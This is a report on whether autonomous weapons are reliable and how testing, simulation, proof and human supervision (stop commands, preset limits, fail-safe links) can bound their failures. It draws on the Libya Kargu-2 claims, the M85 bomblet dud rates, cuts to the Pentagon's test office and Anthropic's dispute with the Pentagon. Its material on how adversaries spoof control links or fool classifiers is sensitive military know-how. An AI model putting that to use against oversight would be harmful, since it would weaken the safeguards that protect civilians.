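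The value of destroyed equipment is also a poor measure of reliability. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". This may be true, but it doesn't show how many drones missed or what else they struck. Anduril's drones may also not be representative of those used in the war, since a Ukrainian deputy prime minister said that 96 per cent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

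### Libya and other claims of fully autonomous attacks

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons against retreating opponents in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish four-rotor munition, and said these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

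The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or a particular person killed in one, although news reports soon described the episode as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, later said that the weapon could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but he had an obvious commercial reason to say so. An autonomous attack may have happened in Libya, but nobody has shown publicly that one did.

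Claims like this are hard to check because a munition leaves the same fragments whether a person or a program chose the target. An investigator would need the weapon's settings, a record of its radio traffic, or testimony from whoever launched it. In November 2026, more than five years after the panel's report, Anews wrote that public information still "does not always establish the degree of human involvement in individual attacks".

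Even a confirmed autonomous attack in Libya would show little about how reliable the weapons were, because the panel had no count of how many munitions had searched for a target or how many had hit something other than a target.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to produce better evidence. It oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress and the head of the department. It judges whether a system is "effective", meaning roughly that troops can complete their missions with it, and "suitable", which covers reliability, safety and training, among other things.

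DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that only 4 of the 11 systems the office could assess for effectiveness were effective (36 per cent), compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. Only 3 of 13 were suitable (23 per cent), compared with 48 per cent over the same nine years. The other ten had shortfalls in reliability and availability, safety or training.

These numbers are small, however. If every system had a 53 per cent chance of being effective, four or fewer out of eleven would still be effective about one year in five. If every system had a 48 per cent chance of being suitable, three or fewer out of thirteen would be suitable about one year in seventeen. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. Many American weapons seem to reach operational tests with serious problems, but these figures are weak evidence that weapons got worse in 2025.

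They are even weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Most of the programmes in the report are crewed aircraft, ships, vehicles, missiles or computer networks, although it also covers several drones and the Aegis modernisation. DOT&E had earlier found reliability problems in an uncrewed minesweeping boat and traced them to the vehicle's design. The Navy said it had corrected them, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. However, a minesweeping boat doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

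The tests were often incomplete. DOT&E rated 16 of 26 tests as adequate, 6 as partly adequate and 4 as inadequate, a similar pattern to earlier years. Sometimes a service had fielded a system before any operational test, or the tested version differed from the one troops received. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office lacked enough data for a full assessment.

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He argued in a memo that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s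 Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former senior defence officials agreed the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that the Pentagon might lose its independent check.

The cuts went ahead, although the office later regained some posts. It had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to totals from figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The land warfare group went from 19 posts to 4 and then 5, and the cyber group went from 10 to 5 and then 9. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain all of that fall, because several factors contributed, including a review of which programmes met the criteria for oversight.

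GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of the remaining 173 systems. The lost posts included those of officers who assess individual weapons. The cuts came just as the armed forces were trying to buy thousands of autonomous drones and boats, many from young companies that describe their own failures as a normal part of development. Some of the office's work may have been unnecessary, and slow testing can also lead to deaths if troops need the weapon, but somebody independent has to be able to tell when a product is past the stage where such failures are normal.

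### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic told the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now called itself, that its Claude models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. American defence agencies used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

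Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems", the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the guardrails they needed did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

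Earlier the same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had written that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. He wrote that it simply wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", and gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm the next day to agree. Otherwise, the department would end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government reserved for American adversaries.

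Amodei was mostly arguing about what the technology can do, and Parnell about what the department intended and who should decide. If the Pentagon really had no interest in such weapons, Anthropic's exception would have hardly restricted it in practice. The department could reply that it shouldn't need a supplier's permission to change its mind. "Human involvement" could mean anything from approving each attack to switching the weapon on. Existing Pentagon policy permits some autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled them out.

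Neither side offered test results on reliability. Amodei's statement deserves some weight because companies rarely announce that their product is unfit for a customer's purpose, and Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do. However, Anthropic also had a public position to defend. His claim does not extend to every autonomous weapon. A Patriot battery does not need a general-purpose language model to follow its rules, and a classifier that recognises tanks may fail in different ways from Claude.

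The testers could have checked the claim more directly by showing a model thousands of pictures of tanks, tractors and ambulances from a war that was not in its training data, telling it what it was allowed to attack, and counting how often it chose an ambulance.

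## Can testing show that a weapon is reliable enough?

Suppose testers show a weapon's software 1,000 pictures of ambulances and it targets none of them. Software that targets 1 ambulance in 2,000 would still pass this test about 61 per cent of the time. To rule out such software, the testers need more pictures, and they can calculate how many.

Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want a weapon that fails at rate *p* to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of slipping through, a standard known as 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

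*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To support a claim that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. For a claim of less than once in a million, they need about three million. When the claimed failure rate *p* is small, the required number of trials *n* is roughly 3/*p*, so supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 95 per cent of such tests. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is good, but if a factory made mostly bad weapons, many of those that passed would still be bad.

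Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the weapon has a chance to fail. If 5,000 harmless people approach the tower gun in a year, it would fire on about five of them at that rate. At one in a million, it would fire on one harmless person every 200 years, but an army with 200 such guns should still expect one such shooting a year.

In 2003, the Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a corrected version did better, testers would need about 61,400 flights without a mistake, even if each flight counted as an independent trial. That is about 50 per cent more flights than coalition aircraft made in the whole war, so even a perfect record in a second war of the same size would not have been enough.

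### What a single failure does to the claim

A test with one failure can still support the same claim, but it has to be much longer. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) calculated the numbers in the first three rows below in *M85*, a study of cluster munitions. The last row uses the same method for a failure rate of one in a million.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With 1 failure | With 2 failures | With 3 failures |
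|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 998 | 1,580 | 2,097 | 2,583 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | about 7.8 million |

Testers who planned 2,995 trials and saw one failure can only claim a failure rate below about 1 in 630. King and colleagues would let them continue to 4,742 trials and, if nothing else went wrong, make the claim they had originally planned, a rate below 1 in 1,000. This is slightly too generous because it gives the weapon a second chance to pass. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5 per cent. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of trials and the number of permitted failures beforehand.

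### Aircraft computers and the limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 set out the argument about testing computers on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A software fault recurs whenever the same conditions recur, but those conditions arise unpredictably, so engineers can describe failures with probabilities.

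A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by correcting faults as they found them and projecting the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after testers removed the first fault to under 0.1 per cent after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft standard after testers removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

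The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), shows the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to find. The paper cites data from other large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

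They also calculated that someone who knows only that a system has run without failure for a given time should expect just a 50 per cent chance that it will run for as long again without failing. If a weapon's software has run perfectly for 1,000 hours, on this evidence alone it is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000.

Few weapons need to meet a one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because armed forces must also protect themselves from the enemy. Some systems are also much easier to test than an aircraft's controls. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could check a program against their standard in 16 days if it received one input a month in service and took only a tenth of a second to process each one. A missile battery that seldom has to decide whether to fire is a little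 like that program, although its radar software runs all the time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini corrected some readers' assumption that they had set one numerical limit for every system. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. The 1993 papers therefore do not prove that adequate testing of a weapon is impossible. An army can realistically run 3,000 trials of a tower gun, and if those trials represent real use, they support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

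### Why trials seldom match a war

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the army that flies 100 drones a night has no failures in fifty nights, it can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,700, provided all 5,000 flights are independent. But if the drones share a flaw, the army has effectively run only fifty trials, and it can claim only that the flaw appears on fewer than about 1 night in 17. Thousands of frames from one video are not independent trials either, because they usually show the same few vehicles in the same light.

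Trials also have to resemble real use, or their results can be misleading. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for using test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The most dangerous situations may be too rare to appear in a trial. Testers can stage them, for instance by unloading the tower gun and having volunteers run towards it as if from a fire. The testers would then know how the gun behaves in an emergency, but they would also need to know how common emergencies are to calculate its overall failure rate.

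Suppose the gun fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless people on ordinary nights but on 1 in 2 of those fleeing an emergency. If 1 in 1,000 of the harmless people who approach are fleeing, the overall rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000, and the emergencies account for five-sixths of it. If the war moves closer and 1 in 100 are fleeing, the rate rises to about 51 in 10,000, although the gun has not changed. The testers would have had to predict how the war would go.

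Enemies also make prediction harder because they look for situations that cause failures. A pattern of paint that makes a classifier mistake a bus for a tank might occur by chance on one bus in a million. Testers could run a million random trials without a failure and still know little about what would happen if an enemy painted that pattern on every bus. Red teams, testers who act as the enemy, can search for such weaknesses. Their findings are useful to engineers but don't give a failure rate, because they aren't a random sample.

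Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier trials. When engineers correct a fault that a trial revealed, the corrected program is no longer quite the one they tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the new version for a long time. If 3,000 realistic trials take six months and the manufacturer sends out an update every month, the army never has a full set of trials for the version it is using.

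The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommended designing software so that engineers can upgrade it in small steps without retesting the whole system. This would make updates cheaper, and armies at war need them quickly. But skipping the full retest is safe only if the changed part can't affect the others. A new map display is probably harmless, but a retrained classifier changes what a drone attacks.

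### Mines and bomblets that should destroy themselves

When mines and cluster munitions fail, they often stay on the ground, where people can count them. This gives an unusual chance to compare how often they fail in trials and in use.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, sets limits for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms combined, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

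To check the combined limit directly with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to leave 2,995 activated mines for 120 days and find none still working. They could run fewer trials by testing the two mechanisms separately. If 10 per cent of mines fail to destroy themselves, and the backup fails in 1 per cent of those, the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testers can support the 10 per cent figure with 29 trials without a failure, and the 1 per cent figure with 299. But if they test the backup on ordinary mines, they have to assume that it works just as well in mines whose main mechanism has failed, and cold weather or a manufacturing defect might disable both mechanisms.

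The same problem arises with software. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining several versions made the system more reliable, but by far less than if they had failed independently. One reason was that some inputs were hard for every version. Two classifiers from rival companies might likewise mistake the same muddy tractor for a tank.

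The M85, a small Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, shows how far trials can differ from combat. If it arms but does not explode on impact, a second mechanism is supposed to destroy it. According to Ynetnews, its manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, claimed that fewer than 1 per cent became duds. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines and published King and colleagues' study, says many countries, including Norway, were persuaded to buy such bomblets by tests showing dud rates as low as 1 per cent.

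Norway's government believed that its own stock met the 1 per cent limit until one test of that stock showed a dud rate of 2.04 per cent and a British test showed 2.3 per cent. In 2006 it ordered a larger trial. The army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets at a field of sand and gravel in the mountains, and 104 of the bomblets, or 1.11 per cent, failed to explode. The dud rate was 0.92 per cent for shells fired with the smaller propellant charge and 1.47 per cent for those fired with the larger one. The larger charge makes the shell fly and spin faster, which puts more strain on the bomblets.

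Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon the same year. King and colleagues counted the dud bomblets at strike sites and used shell remains to estimate how many shells had hit each site. Three sites had enough evidence for firm figures, with failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. The researchers concluded that the M85's overall failure rate in Lebanon was likely around 10 per cent.

The exact failure rate is uncertain, because the study covered only three sites and any missed shell would make the rate look too high, but it was clearly much higher than the manufacturer had claimed. Clearance teams removed 26 duds in two days from an olive grove in Blida. At a 1 per cent failure rate, that many duds would have required about 54 shells, and the researchers saw no sign of anything like that number. Norwegian People's Aid also campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions, but Norway's military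 research establishment helped to carry out the study, and the researchers made their estimates more cautious by leaving out shells that had failed to open correctly.

Chance cannot explain the difference. If the Norwegian bomblets had failed 10 per cent of the time, the trial should have left about 940 duds instead of 104. More trials on the same field would only have given a more precise failure rate for the test conditions. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than those in the trial, and Israeli guns could fire them with a larger charge. Trees and soft soil can also stop bomblets from exploding. However, King and colleagues thought the conditions in Lebanon were generally favourable, so the ground is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

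The Norwegian trial also hardly tested the bomblets' backup, a self-destruct mechanism, because nearly all of them exploded on impact with the hard ground. The mechanism had to act only 35 times, and it failed in 9 of them. Another 95 duds had never armed, so it could not work in them. Without the mechanism, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. On soft ground, more bomblets would have had to rely on it.

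Even a failure rate that sounds low can leave many duds. If every type of cluster munition used in southern Lebanon had failed only 1 per cent of the time, roughly 40,000 duds would have remained there, according to a notice in the September 2025 re-release of Norwegian People's Aid's study *M85* (2007).

### What carries over to software

Some of the M85's failures have mechanical causes. Bomblets age in storage, and spinning or collisions can damage them. Software doesn't age or get damaged in these ways, so an autonomous weapon will not necessarily fail ten times as often in combat as in trials. The ratio could be lower or much higher.

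A dud also has a different effect from an unintended engagement. A bomblet that fails to explode may kill someone later, whereas a classifier that mistakes an ambulance for a tank can cause a new attack immediately. Testing software has some advantages, though. Showing a classifier three million recorded pictures costs much less than firing three million bomblets, and the results apply to every copy of that version with the same sensors.

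A failed bomblet is easier to recognise than a failed classification. Anyone can see that a bomblet has not exploded. To check a classifier's answers, somebody has to know what was in each picture, and even a careful analyst may not be able to tell whether a lorry in a blurred picture was carrying soldiers or farm workers.

The most important lesson from the M85 applies equally to software. A large trial can give a precise result for conditions that differ from those in combat, and it may leave a backup almost untested. If testers show a drone only clear pictures, its classifier may label nearly all of them correctly. The testers will then seldom see what the drone does when the classifier is unsure, which may be what matters most in fog.

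### Simulation

The easiest way to run more trials is to simulate them on a computer. If each simulated encounter takes a tenth of a second, a single computer can run three million in about three and a half days.

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to rely much more on simulation because it thought conventional testing could never check an autonomous system's response to every possible input. It recommended simulating thousands of cases, measuring how often the system meets the required standard, and then running live tests at the extremes to check that the real system behaves like the simulated one. The board also wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems faster, which makes its doubts about conventional testing more persuasive.

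The simulation still has to be accurate. The board found that some Pentagon programmes had built computer models early on but failed to update them when the design changed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests practical, but thought this made it more important to ask whether engineers could trust the simulated environment and the program that checked the results.

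Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the tower gun's simulator leaves out something important, such as people running from a fire, and that if it does, the gun would fail 1 time in 1,000 overall. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, to the estimated chance of failure. This is ten times the one-in-a-million failure rate that three million simulations without a failure might seem to support, and running another three million would not reduce it.

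### Mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover all the cases that testing only samples. Engineers describe a program and its requirements in a formal language and then prove, often with software, that the program always meets those requirements. A proof could show that the tower gun's code never allows a shot when its coordinates put a target on the base's side of the fence. Attempting that proof would have exposed the reversed sign.

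Proof works best for small, clearly defined parts. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can use proof only if they design the system for it from the start. Engineers can write down exactly what it means for a gun to stop after two shots, but not what makes a person in a picture an intruder, because the same picture might show a soldier with a rifle or a farmer with a spade.

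Littlewood and Strigini saw two other weaknesses in proofs. A proof may contain mistakes, and it covers only a formal description of the machine and its surroundings. If the tower gun's position sensor is wrong, a correct proof about its coordinates will not protect people on the base's side. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, without which it is hard to judge how much confidence a proof deserves.

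Engineers therefore often combine proof with other methods. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how a team checked the space-debris robot arm against 20 requirements, including avoiding collisions and using the right force. The team proved some properties beforehand. For others they used monitors, which are small programs that check a system while it runs, and these could detect faults that the team introduced on purpose. The report also describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Engineers had verified aspects of the neural networks that interpret its sonar, so proof is no longer limited to simple rules, although following a pipe is much easier to specify than choosing whom to attack.

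### Learning from use

A monitor can also protect people after the weapon enters service. The Defense Science Board suggested adding an onboard second processor or simulator that could test each command and block any that would break a set of rules. It could also record what the weapon detected and did. On the tower gun, such a monitor could block a third shot, but it might make the same mistakes about targets as the gun, as might the second computer that Russia's proposal would allow.

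Records from real use are better evidence than any trial in one important respect, because a trial has to imitate the conditions of war. But people may already have died in the failures these records reveal. A good record can also end suddenly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell telephone company's American switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990.

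Software that keeps learning in service is the hardest to assess. The board called the Pentagon's methods "inadequate" for such software because its behaviour changes with the data it receives, and an enemy could feed it misleading data. It recommended testing such systems throughout their lives and developing the new methods on logistics software first. Anyone can check whether a delivery plan works, and mistakes in delivery are usually less dangerous than mistakes in an attack.

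The board also suggested that armed forces might begin by looking at how they come to trust people, who also learn. Recruits don't go through 3,000 trials before they get a rifle, but there is a reason to demand this of a machine. Instructors can assume that a recruit who recognises an ambulance in training will also recognise a muddy one, whereas somebody has to test whether a classifier will.

### Putting the evidence together

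An army might have 3,000 clean trials, a proof of a few rules, a large simulation and a manufacturer with a good reputation. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence such evidence justifies when combined. If a manufacturer's method has produced eight good systems out of eight, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will be good ((8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9). A long test without failures would increase confidence further, but they did not expect a dramatic improvement.

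Engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar document, an assurance case, into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For the tower gun, the claim might be that it fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless people at a particular base. The evidence would be 2,995 trials without an error. In the argument, engineers would have to explain why the volunteers in those trials behaved enough like the villagers for the results to apply at the base.

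Richard and colleagues think the case for agentic AI is weakest on this last part. Agentic systems pursue goals over many steps, choose their own sources of information and often remember earlier work. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, for example that a system repeats its behaviour and that its test results stay up to date. Agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions, so an army can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

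The review covers systems that help commanders plan and make decisions. It leaves out rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to a tower gun or a drone with a fixed classifier. It also doesn't assess how well people can supervise these systems. But the same problem of connecting test results to real use arose with the M85, which had no software.

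Richard and colleagues still think developers can support narrow claims if the testing methods are mature enough. Such a claim might cover one kind of mission in a defined setting, or a rule that the software can enforce while it runs. "This drone is reliable" is too broad to test, but 2,995 trials could support the claim that "in daylight and dry weather, this version mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tractors in this valley for tanks", if the trials included enough different tractors and backgrounds.

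They also recommend deciding in advance when evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The claim about the drone might expire when the manufacturer changes the classifier, when the first snow falls, or when the enemy starts disguising tanks as tractors. The army could then ground the drones until it had run new trials, provided that someone noticed the change and had the authority to act on it.

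## How is supervision meant to contain a failure?

No test or proof can rule out every failure of a weapon, so engineers also try to limit the harm each failure can do. Architects do the same when they divide a building with fire doors to contain any fire that starts despite precautions.

According to a presentation to NDIA, an American defence-industry association, some safety analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause an accident. Suppose the tower gun, which must stop after two attacks, can make a third only if its software loses count and a separate mechanical counter also fails. The counter fails 1 time in 1,000. Someone who expects the software to fail only 1 time in 100 would put the risk of a third attack at 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. An analyst who assumes the software will fail puts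 it at 1 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That figure depends only on the counter, which is much easier to test than the software.

Bounded supervision has four layers: limits set beforehand, a person who monitors the weapon, a command that stops it, and a fail-safe state that the weapon enters if it loses its link to that person. Each layer can catch some failures that the others miss.

### Limits set beforehand

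Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that American autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only if they find a match. Such a limit stops the drone over the valley from attacking a bus that its classifier labels correctly. It doesn't help if the classifier labels the bus a tank, because the limit relies on that label.

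Limits on targets and area work best where almost nothing harmless resembles the target. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, introduced in 1979, was designed to lie anchored in deep water, listen for hostile submarines and fire a torpedo at any it detected. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Although nobody supervised the mine after activation, Work considered the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low. Still, a friendly submarine with an out-of-date chart would have lost the protection of knowing where the minefields were.

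On land, the size of the search area matters more. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small flying munition called LOCAAS to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles. Suppose there is one tractor per square mile and the classifier mistakes 1 tractor in 200 for a launcher (both figures are invented). If LOCAAS searched the whole area, the chance of its mistaking at least one tractor for a launcher would be about 27 per cent (1 − 0.995⁶² ≈ 0.27). If it searched half the area, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent. According to Work, the munition passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

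A limit on running time has a similar effect, because a drone that searches for half as long comes across fewer tractors. It also leaves less time for the situation to change. If the bridge on the southern road closes an hour after launch and buses start using the northern road, a drone with a forty-minute limit is already flying back. Neither limit protects people who are in the permitted area while the drone is searching.

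A limit on the number of attacks is the only one of these measures that works even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong. A drone limited to one attack can still attack the wrong target, but it can't attack again as long as the limit itself holds, whether the failure is caused by fog, an old map or a reversed sign in a calculation.

### Monitoring, stopping and losing the link

A person who monitors the weapon can catch some errors that the weapon's limits allow. The families who ran from the burning village crossed the fence at night and were within fifty metres of it, so every limit on the tower gun allowed the attack. A soldier who could see the fire might have understood why they were running, but the heat sensor's picture alone would not have shown the reason. Monitoring therefore helps only if the person is paying attention, and it helps most when they have information the computer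 lacks.

The stop command has to work even when the computer doesn't. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion article, repeats Scharre's comparison of an autonomous weapon with a "runaway gun", a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the shooter releases the trigger. The tower gun with the stuck relay fails in the same way. If the soldier's button only sends a message to the computer, pressing it achieves nothing, because the computer has already signalled the gun to stop. A button that cuts power to the firing circuit would work, provided the stuck relay couldn't bypass the cut. Operators can't stop a bullet once it has been fired, although Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight.

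Nobody can send a stop command over a dead link, so the weapon needs a way to detect the loss and stop firing. Engineers can do this by making its permission to fire expire unless it is renewed. For example, the control room might send a gun a signal every second, and the gun would hold its fire whenever no signal had arrived for a set time. If a malfunctioning gun attacks every 10 seconds and waits 15 seconds before it holds its fire, it will make one or two more attacks after the link fails. A two-second wait would usually prevent any more attacks, but the gun would also stop during interruptions of only a few seconds.

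A gun that needs a continuing signal from its control room to fire will stop if the signal is lost. But if an enemy imitates the control room, the gun will keep receiving permission to fire. Hall mentions a worse case, in which a cyber attack gives the enemy control of the weapon. An attacker can get in through the same link that lets a supervisor stop the weapon.

The fail-safe state also has to suit the weapon. A tower gun can just stop firing, but a drone that stopped would fall out of the sky, and the Navy's drone boats became a hazard to other vessels when they stopped. A drone over the valley might instead disarm its missiles and fly home, but if jamming has also disrupted its satellite navigation, it may not be able to find its way. Its designers have to choose a second-best state for that case, such as landing in the nearest empty field, where the enemy may find it.

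### How many attacks happen before a stop

Suppose the army installs the faulty software with the reversed sign on the tower gun, and the gun starts firing at people inside the base, once every 10 seconds. The gun's operator sits at a distant headquarters. The picture takes 5 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 8 seconds to notice the problem and 5 to decide what to do. The stop command takes another 5 seconds to reach the gun, which takes 2 seconds to stop. The total stopping time is 25 seconds.

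If *r* is the rate of wrong attacks, *T* is the stopping time and *L* is any preset limit on the number of attacks, then the number of wrong attacks *N* is roughly

*N* ≈ the smaller of *r* × *T* and *L*

Without a limit, *N* is about 2.5 (25 ÷ 10), an average of two and three attacks. If nothing looks wrong until the first shot, the operator's 25 seconds start with that shot, and the gun attacks three times, at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. The operator can prevent the first attack only if the gun displays its intended target and then waits longer than the stopping time before it fires.

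Any delay in the link counts twice, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. Hall's example requirements for passing target data between systems set a maximum delay of 5 seconds and a goal of 2. Cutting the delay from 5 seconds to 2 in each direction would reduce the stopping time from 25 seconds to 19, and the average number of wrong attacks from 2.5 to 1.9. The operator would account for 13 of the remaining 19 seconds.

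The reversed sign is a common-mode failure. The next table shows what happens if 50 guns get the update and all start firing at once. The last column assumes that each gun may attack only once before somebody has to authorise it again.

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks with no limit | With one attack per authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| One gun, which its operator stops after 25 seconds | 2.5 | 1 |
| 50 guns, which their operators all stop after 25 seconds | 125 | 50 |
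| 50 guns, which one operator stops in turn, 5 seconds apart | about 740 | 50 |
| 50 guns, one of which stops after 25 seconds and the other 49 after ten minutes | about 2,940 | 50 |

The figures are a worst case, because guns run out of ammunition or people to shoot at. But they show that the preset limit becomes more valuable as supervision gets slower. The limit prevents 75 wrong attacks with 50 alert operators, and about 2,890 if headquarters takes ten minutes to realise that the other bases have the same problem.

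The total stays at 50 only if nobody renews the authorisations. If the soldiers at each base take the first shooting for an isolated mistake and authorise their gun twice more, the total could reach 150. The limit gives people time to work out what has happened, but it only helps if they do so before authorising the gun again.

### How an American safety standard grades software

The US armed forces have a general method for deciding how much safety work a system requires, and they use it for everything from trucks to missiles. The main text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. A US Air Force supplement that cites the amended version still refers to the five software categories in the 2012 text.

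For most hazards, the standard rates risk by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. A "catastrophic" accident could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. A "critical" one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. The two lower grades are "marginal" and "negligible". A hazard that could kill someone and is likely to happen sometime in the life of the system is rated a "high" risk.

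For software, the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. According to the standard, past failures can't be used to estimate the reliability of software as they can for hardware, because most software is written for one purpose. Software then gets a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The table gives the index for the two most severe kinds of accident.

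| Control category | What the software does | Index if the accident could be catastrophic | Index if it could be critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can detect a problem and safely intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 |
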